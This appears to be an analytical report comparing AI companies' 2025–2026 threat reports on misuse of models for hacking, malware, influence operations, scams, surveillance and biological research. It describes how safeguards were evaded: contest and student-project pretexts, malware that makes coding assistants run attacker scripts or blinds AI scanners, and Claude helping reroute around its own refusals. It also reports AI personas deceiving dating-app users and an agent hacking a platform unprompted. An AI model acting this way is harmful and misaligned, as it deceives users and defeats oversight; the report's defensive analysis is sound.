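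The Russian group, GTG-20006, resembles Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. It mostly targeted Ukrainian officials and soldiers, and companies that make military drones. The group copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days analyzing it, which revealed who supplied the parts and gave details of an unannounced product. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

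GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from compiling lists of targets to organizing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its automated workflows rebuilt malware that security products had detected, registered domains, sent phishing emails and monitored for victims who fell for them. The operators picked each target, directed the work inside victims' networks and adjusted the workflows' instructions. Some scheduled jobs, such as renewing stolen access and copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran without human involvement.

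GTG-10007 probably worked from Changsha, in China's Hunan province. It had Claude study the software inside network and security appliances around the clock, suggest possible flaws, write code to exploit them and test that code on copies in the group's own lab. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its lab, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The group also ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect public material such as US military contract notices.

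The group took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its members stepped in mainly to develop the tools, read the results and handle intrusions once the workflows had found a way in. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the group's collection of public material matched state intelligence priorities. But the group's hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China, which would be unusual for a Chinese state operation. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

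The attacker behind GTG-50020 had earlier broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. After stealing about 26 gigabytes from one victim, the attacker sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either as ransom or from a buyer. The attacker then manipulated an AI vendor's automated testing system into exposing the credentials it held, including keys for several companies' models, and used the same approach, with small changes, against about 30 other AI companies. For each target, the attacker wrote a file defining the scope, and AI agents did the scouting and attacking. Another set of agents tested web applications without supervision.

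GTG-50020 wanted access to a pre-release Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and Anthropic says that all of them failed and that nobody got into its own systems. This is a success for the company's security, but it doesn't show how the unreleased model would have behaved if the attacker had used it.

### Access under other people's names

Several of these attackers used Claude through other people's accounts. Customers accidentally leave API keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, and criminals search for them automatically. Others find keys inside companies they have hacked, or infect people's computers with malware that steals logins. Brokers buy the stolen access and supply it to resellers, who sell cheap use of AI models and replace each key when it stops working.

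An attacker with a stolen key can hide behind its owner, sell the key, or run up the owner's bill. ShinyHunters used one key, stolen from a victim's software supplier, for about three weeks in attacks on other organizations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50020 switched to an AI vendor's keys as soon as it had them and used them to keep attacking that vendor.

GTG-50029, an attacker working alone, ran a whole campaign on stolen keys in the spring of 2026, rotating among them. The attacker targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and the stolen data included about 140,000 records with people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the attacker also built a search engine for this data and older leaks, which let anyone look up people linked to the political movement under attack by name.

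Customers of resellers can be victims too. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised discounted access to Claude. It secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers.

This trade weakens any safeguard that depends on knowing who the user is. When Anthropic bans an attacker who is using a stolen key, it bans a legitimate customer's account, and the attacker may have another key ready. Regional restrictions fail in the same way. Classifiers are less affected because they screen requests, whoever owns the account. Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs. Checking a scientist's or security tester's identity once is of limited use if someone can later steal their credentials.

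### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Attackers gave AI more freedom, although the change was uneven. GTG-1002's framework waited for approval at each major escalation. In 2026, the ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 all ran agents for hours or days with little supervision. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also warned against equating autonomy with harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. It gave no new figure to compare with the 80 to 90%, so it is unclear how much the model's share has grown.

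Attacks also became faster, at least in the cases Anthropic chose to describe. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The lone hacker behind GTG-50029 got into at least a third of 42 targets, whereas GTG-1002 succeeded against only a handful of its 30. But political parties and their suppliers are probably easier to hack than major technology companies and government agencies, so the comparison makes the later campaign look more impressive than it was.

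Anthropic made a strong claim about skill, writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributed GTG-10007's research to two Chinese undergraduates, but they are a poor example of unskilled attackers. They studied computer and communication engineering and worked alongside other operators. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. The ShinyHunters collective and Russian intelligence weren't beginners either.

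The tools are better evidence. In 2025, the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation was building the framework. By 2026, anyone could download a public framework that did much of the same work, and GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used one. The rise in higher-risk users among the 832 banned accounts Anthropic studied is consistent with this change.

The methods changed less. Anthropic wrote that the 2026 attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, but that the economics had changed. Beaumont had said something similar about GTG-1002's techniques. Familiar methods do not make the attacks less dangerous, because a defender who could cope with one competent intruder may not cope with dozens of cheap attempts at once.

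In the 2026 cases, attackers used models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus classes. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its newer and more capable classes, and pointed to safeguards that greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The only case in the September report involving either class was about distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers. Good safeguards could explain the lack of hacking cases, but so could the shorter time attackers have had with these models, or misuse that Anthropic has not yet found.

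The reports are vaguer about the exact models. In November 2025 Anthropic named Claude Code but not the model running in it, and in September 2026 it listed the model classes for all the cyber cases together, without versions. Each system card covers a particular model, so an outsider can't tell which one to check against GTG-1002 or GTG-20006.

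## State hackers and AI-built malware in the reports of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also caught hackers using AI, but through early 2026 their reports were mostly less alarming than Anthropic's. The three companies tended to conclude that AI saved attackers time without giving them new abilities. Google's view has changed the most since then, and its reports contain the most technical evidence on whether AI only speeds up known attacks or makes new ones possible.

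### What state hackers asked Gemini for

In January 2025 Google found that threat actors were using Gemini, its family of models, mostly for productivity gains. Many of the state-backed cases it has published since then fit that description. APT42, an Iranian group, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose hackers pose as recruiters, used Gemini to study defense and cybersecurity companies, including their job roles and salaries.

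At first Google often couldn't tell what came of such requests. In February 2026 it reported more links to real operations. UNC6418, a group Google has not attributed to any country, used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. The group soon sent phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. This link between the requests and an attack is better evidence of harm than a chat log alone, but Gemini's help was simple research.

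In November 2025, Google described how a China-linked hacker got around Gemini's safeguards. Gemini first refused to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into. When the hacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which security enthusiasts practice hacking, Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The hacker then used the same excuse for phishing and for building web shells, small programs that give an attacker control of a hacked web server.

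Google pointed out that the same questions would have been innocent from a real contestant. It says it used the case to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini, but it did not publish a test of whether posing as a contestant still works.

An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, used a similar trick, pretending to be a student finishing a university project. It also gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. UNC795, a Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, but Gemini did not comply when the group tried to build things that broke Google's rules.

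By May 2026 some groups were working on a larger scale. Google observed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google judged that the resulting stock of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Other hackers were experimenting with a plug-in for Claude Code that contained more than 85,000 real cases of software flaws, which a Chinese platform had collected between 2010 and 2016. The cases steer the model toward examining code as an experienced specialist would.

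### Malware that calls a model while running

Hackers often use a model to write malware and then send the finished program to a victim. In 2025 Google found malware for the first time that contacts a model while running to get new code or instructions. The table covers the main examples from Google's reports of November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026.

| Malware | What the AI does | Evidence of use |
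|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that gather system information and copy documents | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches an infected computer for more secrets to steal, using AI tools already installed there | Google observed it in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's code to evade antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Proof of concept |
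| HONESTCUE | Writes code that downloads and runs a second piece of malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Reads the screen of an Android phone and decides where to tap | Working malware, but Google described no victims |

In November 2025 Google called this "a new operational phase of AI abuse", but the evidence from live attacks was more modest. PROMPTSTEAL, used by the Russian group APT28, is disguised as an image-generation program. In the background it prompts Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese model hosted on Hugging Face, for one-line Windows commands, runs them without checking them, and sends the results to the attackers. A programmer could have written the same commands into the malware in advance, so the model gave APT28 a new way to do something it could already do.

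PROMPTFLUX was more ambitious, and one version was designed to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour. But its developer had disabled the function that would have installed the new code, and Google found that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network. Google's headline claim about malware that changes itself mid-attack was therefore based in good part on a program that was still in testing.

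If a program depends on someone else's model, the provider can cut off its access. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, which carried a fixed API key. PROMPTSPY's developers designed it so that they could send it a new key remotely. PROMPTSPY is also the most flexible of the six. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes to perform.

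The HONESTCUE malware exposes a gap in the safeguards. It prompts Gemini for ordinary-looking code, and Google conceded that nobody would be likely to consider the prompt malicious without context. Refusals and classifiers that work well against openly criminal requests may have no effect on such a prompt.

Hackers have also used AI to disguise malware in simpler ways. Google found two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organizations. Both were padded with harmless code that a model had written to hide the malicious parts. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Unlike most of the programs in the table, these two are known to have reached real targets.

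### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

The first zero-day exploit that Google believes someone developed with AI was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. Prominent criminals working together planned to use it against many targets at once. Google says it may have found the exploit before they could use it, so the case is evidence of a planned attack, not of harm to victims.

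The flaw was in the program's logic. Its developers required the second check but also wrote an exception to it, based on a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted. An attacker with a valid password could use the exception to skip the check. Most automated scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they would miss a logic error in code that runs as written. Google argues that a language model can work out what the developers intended and notice that the exception defeats it.

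A skilled human reviewer could also find such a flaw. AI may have helped these criminals find what ordinary scanners miss, for much less than a specialist would charge. That would be a real gain for them even if the best hackers could already do it.

How much the model contributed is less certain. Google inferred that a model was involved from the script's structure and content, including its textbook layout and invented severity score. Those features are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked for a script.

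### Attacks that run unattended

By the autumn of 2026, Google had evidence from attacks on real victims. In the main case in its September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, an attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems, then set up an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and some text files of instructions. The chatbot's agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and switched internet addresses, with little human input. Investigators at Mandiant suspected a financial motive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*.

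The attackers stole thousands of credentials from other organizations and people in less than six hours. The traffic came from the first victim's own cloud systems, so it looked legitimate. CyberInsider reported that Google's researchers thought the case mattered because of how quickly and independently AI had combined existing hacking techniques.

The same report describes attacks by a group called UNC6780, which Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. The group spread malware through public collections of software that programmers reuse. The malware planted files in the folders used by AI coding assistants so that the assistants would run the attackers' scripts. The group also hid text in its code that was meant to make AI security scanners fail or skip the malicious part. Hackers could not have carried out these attacks a few years earlier because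 the attacks depend on the victims' use of AI, but an attacker could write such files without any help from a model.

In November Google reported what it considers a larger step, an exposed server running a system its researchers named exploit_agent. The system continuously compares old and new versions of widely used web software to find the flaws that have just been fixed, writes exploits for them and launches these against computers whose owners haven't installed the fixes yet. Comments in the code were in Russian, and data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that Google's analysts believe no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion.

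The server held data stolen from victims, so this was more than an experiment. But Matthews (2026) noted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked. Somebody also built the system and probably chose the French targets. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Bernardone (2026), in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, that the attacker had used models to automate every step up to gaining unauthorized access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more cautiously as "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in".

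The scale of other attacks is clearer. In August 2026 hackers compromised customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software. Bernardone describes a campaign against hundreds of organizations in which attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets. Google also saw attackers use two publicly available hacking frameworks, one in an intrusion at a US aerospace organization and the other to scan organizations across Asia.

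These tools leave traces that security teams can recognize, and some of their exploits don't work. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most of them did not work and AI had probably generated them.

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is weak evidence that AI was helping attackers find flaws, because one month may be unusual and the count does not show which attackers used AI. Exploit_agent would not have added to the count, since it attacks flaws that software makers have already fixed.

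Exploit_agent is also hard for any single AI company to stop, because it can use either commercial models or models running on the attacker's own hardware, where there is no account to ban. Attackers can also buy stolen logins for commercial models. Mitchell reports that the average black-market price of logins for AI services more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand is growing faster than supply.

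### More cautious accounts from Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's clearest example of attackers using AI in their everyday work is Jasper Sleet, its name for North Koreans who get remote technology jobs under false identities. The fraud is older than ChatGPT, but AI makes it easier to produce a believable applicant and to keep up with the work once hired. "Productivity" may be too mild a word even for this use if AI lets a worker pass an interview in English that he would otherwise have failed.

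In March 2026, Microsoft judged in *AI as tradecraft* that agentic misuse was still experimental, citing limits on reliability and the risks to attackers' own operations. Anthropic had already published the GTG-1002 case, but the two accounts are compatible, because a few advanced operations can exist while most attackers still use AI as an assistant. Microsoft may also find it hard to tell an agent from an ordinary script by the traces on its customers' systems.

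Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, is more urgent. It says AI is speeding up both attack and defense and has "compressed the security cycle from days to minutes". Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reported the company's warning that attackers had gained the advantage over defenders. This is still a claim about speed and scale, but it differs greatly from Microsoft's view in February 2024, when the company called AI just another productivity tool.

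OpenAI gave its clearest assessment of hackers in October 2025, when it concluded that they were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster and were not getting novel offensive capabilities from its models. Its cases included the Russian-speaking malware developer and the suspected North Korean and Chinese hackers.

The verdict is consistent with those cases, but the cases can't show what the models were capable of. ChatGPT refused the malware developer's openly malicious requests, so that case is better evidence about safeguards than about the model's limits. OpenAI also couldn't see what hackers did with other companies' models.

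OpenAI's threat reports of June and October 2026 were about influence operations, so they did not update its verdict on hackers. Stronger evidence of what its models could do came from an accident. In the summer of 2026, as Otto recalls, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. No criminal had directed it, so the incident doesn't contradict what OpenAI had said about its users in 2025. But it makes that verdict a poor guide to what a hacker could get from the company's later models if the safeguards failed.

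### Faster attacks or new ones?

The table compares the companies' main conclusions with Anthropic's. Each company relied mostly on its own evidence, which changed over time.

| Date | Company | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Google | Mostly productivity gains | Use of Gemini |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | One ransomware seller could not have built the product without Claude | Claude accounts |
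| October 2025 | OpenAI | Old methods, carried out faster | ChatGPT accounts |
| November 2025 | Google | No longer just productivity gains | Malware samples and use of Gemini |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in one campaign | Claude accounts |
| February 2026 | Google | No breakthrough capabilities | Use of Gemini and malware samples |
| March 2026 | Microsoft | A force multiplier; agents not yet used at scale | Attacks on customers and cloud services |
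| May 2026 | Google | Industrial-scale use and a first AI-developed zero-day | Exploit code, break-in investigations and use of Gemini |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | AI did or orchestrated the work in most of its hacking cases | Claude accounts |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | Security cycle cut from days to minutes | Attacks on customers and cloud services |
| November 2026 | Google | First exploitation with no human in the loop | An attacker's exposed server |

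The companies disagreed most sharply in the winter of 2025–26. Three months after Anthropic reported GTG-1002, Google wrote that it had not yet seen state hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". One reason is that GTG-1002 used Claude, while Google was looking mainly at Gemini. Another is that Anthropic emphasized how much of the work the AI did, while Google was looking for abilities that would change the whole field. GTG-1002 relied mostly on ordinary security tools, so it could be highly automated without meeting Google's standard.

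Anthropic and OpenAI differed on whether AI gives hackers new abilities. Anthropic described a ransomware seller who apparently used AI to build a product beyond the seller's own competence. Two months later, OpenAI reported no novel capability among the hackers it had caught. A general finding like OpenAI's can easily miss cases where AI lets someone make a familiar kind of malware for the first time. Costello makes a similar point about small criminal groups, which can use AI for work that might once have required a specialist.

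By November 2026 Google and Anthropic largely agreed about attackers' methods. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that attackers were mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. Anthropic had said much the same in September. The two companies still disagree about which attack was the first of its kind. Google says it was exploit_agent, but Anthropic had already described a Russian group's scheduled jobs, which ran with nobody involved. Google's claim is easier to defend if it is limited to finding a flaw, writing the exploit and breaking in.

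Google's verdicts may have changed partly because its evidence improved. Its strongest cases came from malware, investigations of break-ins and an attacker's own server, while the conversations with Gemini mostly showed research, coding help and early attempts to build automated tools. With chat logs alone, Google might have stayed closer to its January 2025 verdict. OpenAI's conclusion should therefore be treated with caution, because it rested mostly on what people typed into ChatGPT.

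On the evidence so far, AI has mostly made known attacks faster and cheaper, and has given some attackers abilities that only others had before. The zero-day exploit is the best candidate for a new capability, but it is uncertain how much the model helped find the flaw. Novelty is too narrow a test for a safety argument, however. The six-hour theft of thousands of credentials used no new technique, so a company that counted only novel capabilities would have to leave it out of its risk estimate.

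## Influence operations, scams and surveillance

Most of the published cases outside hacking concern people who used AI to spread propaganda, cheat victims out of money or watch a government's critics. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes four influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion) and two scams. Anthropic's September report describes influence operations, about ten surveillance cases and the network of deceptive dating apps. The models mostly wrote, translated or coded material that would be harmless if other people used it.

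### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

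The user also had ChatGPT edit reports on many other "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to these reports, 300 people worked on such operations in the user's province alone. The reports also described operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, forging US county court documents, and spreading a false obituary of the activist Jie Lijian with photos of a gravestone. OpenAI corroborated some of this. Voice of America had reported the fake death notices in 2023, and OpenAI found the hashtag from the Takaichi campaign on several websites.

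Hardly anyone saw the Takaichi posts. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. By the user's own figures, fewer than 150 of the wider effort's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms got over 300 shares or comments. But the user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether because of the harassment, and view counts can't measure that kind of harm.

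This case is hard to use as evidence that safeguards work, because the refusal held but the campaign went ahead with other tools. ChatGPT did help with office work, which a developer could hardly block without also blocking millions of ordinary users.

### How far propaganda travels

OpenAI and Anthropic rate most influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale published by the Brookings Institution. The rating depends on how far material spreads beyond the accounts and communities where it started. The table gives examples from both companies' cases.

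| Category | Spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no breakout | Chinese accounts attacking US tariffs and technology policy |
| Two | Several platforms, but little sign of a real audience | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Posts written for Rybar, a Russian network |
| Four | Mainstream media | Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic |
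| Five and Six | Broad public attention or an effect on policy | A Russian front research center in Latin America, rated Five |

Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. People linked to the network used ChatGPT to write posts, some for Rybar's own accounts and some for accounts with no declared connection to it. OpenAI's investigators searched the internet for exact matches to the model's text and checked public view counts. They found the posts spread widely across social media but saw no mainstream news outlets amplifying them, so they put the operation at the top of Category Three.

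One batch of posts came close to an experiment, because a single prompt produced seven tweets and six different X accounts each posted one. The most-seen tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-seen got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The tweets weren't identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but OpenAI reasonably concluded that the size of the account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI.

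The scale ranks operations by the kind of spread they achieve, and a higher category does not necessarily mean that an operation reached more readers or changed more minds. In another Russian operation, a ChatGPT user wrote articles that African news sites published, many of them under the name of an academic who apparently doesn't exist. One of the operation's Facebook pages had some 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, yet the news articles put it in Category Four, above Rybar. The scale is also of little use for assessing covert pressure on individuals. OpenAI rated one operation's public posts at the low end of Category Two but had too little evidence to assess the operation's social engineering. It did not rate the "cyber special operations".

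A high rating is also weak evidence that the model contributed much. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the Latin American research center in Category Five, and it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. The Russians running the center used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior. They also used it to create fake leaked documents, but Antoniuk reported that much of the center's published material seemed to be original research by its unwitting local staff.

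An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI found that campaigns to place false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

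AI played an even smaller part in the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that rated countries on their "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. ChatGPT had written only social media posts, most of them promoting the site. Jessica Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, noted that the institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it.

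Claude did more of the work in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator used it to write scripts and posts for a radio station that the Wagner Group had founded, along with staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also helped score employees' articles and recommended whom to fire. The operator asked it to name real people as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it, but gave no estimate of how many people listened.

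Most of the influence material Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest reach came through state media. But Anthropic often catches campaigns before they have had time to reach an audience, so their low reach is weak evidence that they would have failed.

### Surveillance

The Chinese accounts that attacked US tariffs also asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring public opinion online. The system would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI did not report that anyone built the system. OpenAI has also mentioned Chinese government entities that asked for help drafting a proposal to track the travel of people classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related".

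The surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service got much further. The consultant who built it used Claude for most of the engineering and designed the system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognize people by voice when they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, and produce a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, the dossier component does not require a warrant.

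The figure of 25 million describes what the system can cover, not how many people Mali's security services have investigated or detained with it. Anthropic cited reports by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that those services have abducted journalists and opposition figures. These reports make serious harm plausible, but they don't connect any particular abduction to the software.

Some cases with far fewer targets are as worrying, including one that would not register in an engagement score at all. A police academy student in China asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Communist Party's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive summonses and close monitoring.

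An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur army units. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The uplift is easier to see here than in most propaganda cases, because the operator would otherwise have needed an interpreter.

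### Scams and the dating apps

Scams usually have three stages, which OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) calls the ping (contacting strangers), the zing (stirring up excitement or panic) and the sting (taking the money). Every scam operation OpenAI had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale, usually to translate or to produce messages and social media content.

One network, probably in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms, and one linked website impersonated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets, but also to produce advertisements and a fake New York bar membership card. They asked for consultation fees, deposits or a 15% "service fee" before the victims could receive their supposedly recovered money.

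The scammers' messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had publicly warned about the scam. Those warnings are independent evidence that the scam was real, but they don't show how much of the loss was due to ChatGPT.

Anthropic had much better data on the dating apps, because Claude was talking to the victims. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude's personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person.

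About three-quarters of the profiles users saw were Claude personas instructed never to admit to being automated. The rest belonged to paid gig workers, who made video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. Users, mostly unaware of this, paid for in-app coins to keep matching and chatting. The studio's software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

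Anthropic published no figure for the money users lost. It found that the safeguards had almost no effect, since Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the charges and the deception were not visible in any single exchange.

### Several models in one operation

The dating studio divided the work among several companies' models. Claude ran the personas, a smaller model suggested replies for the gig workers and moderated photos, and an image model made profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers, none of which could have understood the whole scheme from its own logs.

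An OpenAI report from October 2025 had described the same habit in a Russian influence operation, which used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Scripps News reported that many of the groups in that report combined ChatGPT with models such as Claude or DeepSeek. The Russian user who wrote for African news sites asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Gemini. The Chinese police user claimed that teams in the province had tried running DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers, where no provider could see the requests or close an account.

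Each company can therefore accurately report that its model contributed little to an operation that did a lot of harm. A developer that tests only whether its own model refuses will overestimate how much its safeguards reduce the harm, because users can take a refused request elsewhere. If it looks only at what its model added, it may dismiss help that was useful in combination with other models.

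### A poor fit with arguments about catastrophe

Safety arguments built around catastrophe address single, severe events. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a catastrophe has to kill at least 1,000 people, so the dating apps would not count however many people they cheated. If each of the 25,000 users had lost $50, the total would have been $1.25 million in two weeks, but no individual loss would have been large enough to attract much attention.

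The usual refusal tests don't suit scams either. A red team can ask a model for instructions to make a pathogen and record whether it refuses. The same test isn't useful for a request to translate "I miss you" into Indonesian, because almost everyone who asks has an innocent reason. A claim about safeguards against fraud would need evidence of how quickly the company notices a suspicious pattern and how many people scammers reach before then.

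Few safety frameworks set a risk threshold for influence operations, scams or surveillance. Google has one for manipulation, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework. Where a framework has no threshold, even a well-documented case of misuse cannot move a model to a higher risk level.

This arrangement is defensible because frameworks for catastrophic risk exist to prevent irreversible harm, and adding every kind of fraud could distract from that purpose. Usage policies and criminal law also already cover scams. The defense is much weaker for the Malian surveillance system, which Anthropic cannot switch off and which a government could use against its opponents for years.

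## Biological research and conventional weapons

Biological weapons are the one danger covered by both Anthropic's September 2026 threat report and its February *Risk Report*. The threat report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of such weapons, and six cases of work on conventional weapons such as missiles and drones. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep beginners from making known weapons, and in the biological cases they mostly worked as designed. But the users were working scientists, and in three of the five cases their research went ahead with little or no interference.

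The table summarizes Anthropic's account of the biological cases.

| Subject | Claude model | What the classifiers did | Help from Claude | How Anthropic found the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Undisclosed | Blocked a grant application, but not later editing | Editing of research write-ups | A classifier blocked a request |
| Avian influenza | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work on weak models | Data analysis, study design and editing | Undisclosed |
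| Orthopoxviruses | Opus 5 | Did not block it | A complete grant application | Undisclosed |
| Venoms | Undisclosed | Mostly did not block it | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimize them | Undisclosed |
| Toxins | Undisclosed | Mostly did not block it | Redesign of toxins on a computer, and progress reports | Undisclosed |

### Chikungunya and avian influenza

The blocked grant application that led Anthropic to a covert platform for life scientists was about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. It proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, in this case the ability to spread and to evade the immune system. Anthropic pointed out that a deliberate release would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak because the virus already circulates.

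The research continued despite the block. After the operator regained access, Claude helped edit write-ups of the work, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. Anthropic inferred from the write-ups that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The platform's developer also changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

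Anthropic counts this among the cases in which its classifiers "robustly guard content" they were designed to restrict. That description is fair for the grant application but generous for the case as a whole, because Claude later helped with both the write-ups and getting around its own refusals.

In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about highly pathogenic avian influenza. The researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and how it causes severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. The research plan was at an early stage and included work on mutations associated with airborne spread. Anthropic thinks the researcher's group probably had the viruses in its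 laboratory.

The researcher did all of this on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says its classifiers block such work on its stronger models, which forced the researcher to use weaker ones. If so, this is the best evidence in the report that a safeguard reduced the help someone got, instead of only catching the person afterward. But Anthropic published no record of its classifiers blocking the researcher on a stronger model, and price or habit could also explain the choice.

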